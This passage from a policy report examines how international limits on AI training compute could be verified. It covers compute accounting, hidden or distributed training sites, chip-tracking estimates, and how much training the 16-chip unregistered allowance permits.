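| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and his co-authors believe that a complete version of any approach could verify compliance by itself. Using several would guard against the failure of one. If three independent approaches each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time.

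They found a plausible way around every practical difficulty they identified, but expect that states could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. For the next few years, a country would therefore have to rely heavily on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise describes whistleblower programmes as a likely key part of verification.

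The six approaches are meant for operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they are suited to policing a limit on large runs, including the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The figures for converting an oracle into an agent are far below that scale.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a system of compute accounting in which an operator produces a verifiable receipt for each job and shows that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If they add up to less, the unaccounted-for compute could have gone to a hidden training run.

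Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each sustaining $5 \times 10^{14}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. In 30 days it can perform about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the site's accounts are accurate to 1%, up to $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP could go unexplained. That is too little for a run at MIRI's upper limit of $10^{24}$, but 13 times the lower limit of $10^{22}$, at which a developer first needs approval. One pass through Xiao and colleagues' 78 records took about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, so the accounts would have to be accurate to about one part in two million to reveal it.

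Verification also has drawbacks for people who obey the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. As safeguards, they would limit it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. A country that wanted to detect small conversions would have to give up the limit to large-scale computing.

### Secret and scattered sites

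Inspectors can only meter sites they know about. A developer might build a secret data centre, or distribute the training over many small sites connected by the internet. MIRI's draft agreement forbids such distributed training, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original version dealt with it inadequately.

A MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments on distributed training. Based on the results, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s, to its definition of a cluster that owners must register. According to the simulation, this change forces anyone secretly training a leading model to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost.

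Such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI therefore thinks somebody would very probably reveal it, or that chip tracking and surprise inspections would uncover it. If each of 20,000 sites independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation, the chance that at least one would expose it is about 86%.

That protection would weaken as training required less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after four years a developer could train an equally capable model with about 250 sites. At the same risk per site, the chance of exposure would be only about 2.5%. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent such efficiency gains. The simulated results are extrapolations to a scale that nobody has reached, and the full report was still forthcoming when MIRI published its summary.

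In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, released "AI 2040: Plan A", which takes a different approach to secret sites. It describes how the US and China might manage AI together if the US made consistently good decisions. The two countries would control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them into declared data centres that each country's auditors could inspect. Companies could still train more capable models there, up to a ceiling that both countries would raise together.

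*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Very large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records would help find the rest. The writer expects the technology for monitoring the sites to take one to two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think chips custom-built for verification would take six to ten years. Both estimates could be right if governments attached monitoring devices to chips they already had.

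The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. A country with a million H100s could hide 15,000 of them. Working together at $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second each, these would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 37 hours and $5 \times 10^{26}$ in just over two years. Plan A estimates that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and therefore regards the missing chips as tolerable for a limited period. A ban on all runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would have much less room for error.

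The 98.5% figure is open to doubt. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the median error in intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military assets at about 15%, although its author expects chips to be easier to count. Plan A also assumes that the US and China reach an agreement.

### What sixteen chips can do

Even perfect chip tracking would leave some computing power unmonitored, because MIRI's agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. MIRI puts their combined maximum speed at about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, or roughly $10^{15}$ each. If the chips achieve half of that, a run of $C$ operations takes

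$$t = \frac{C}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} = \frac{C}{8 \times 10^{15}} \text{ seconds.}$$

| Size of run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, one pass through Xiao and colleagues' 78 records | 15 minutes |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP, MIRI's lower limit | about two weeks |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP, MIRI's upper limit | four years |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 500 times the upper limit | about 2,000 years |

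These times are slightly shorter than the earlier ones for the same chips because the assumed speed is higher. The 16-chip allowance makes it very hard to train a large model from scratch.

It is a very weak barrier to further training of an existing model. By the estimate used for the approval committee, the 16 chips could train the 20-billion-weight predictor on about 60 billion tokens of RL in two weeks. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn its base model into R1, which 16 chips of similar speed could supply in just over a year.

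The real times would probably be longer, because chips seldom reach half their maximum speed while a model is generating attempts. Memory also limits the size of the model. Training all of a model's weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion weights, though methods such as LoRA need much less. The developer would also need good tasks and skilled staff, and Xiao and colleagues started from a model that was already built for agent work. These obstacles might delay a small group by months, but a chip register would not record any of them.

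Lowering the allowance wouldn't solve the problem. To make the 15-minute run take a year, a government would have to limit unmonitored computers to about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations a second, which is slower than an ordinary laptop. Shavit rejects rules on people's personal computers because enforcing them would require surveillance he considers highly unacceptable.

To prevent small conversions, a government would therefore have to control access to the weights, for example through a permit that requires them to stay in a named data centre. Inspectors there could demand a transcript of any further training, which they couldn't do once somebody had published or stolen the weights.
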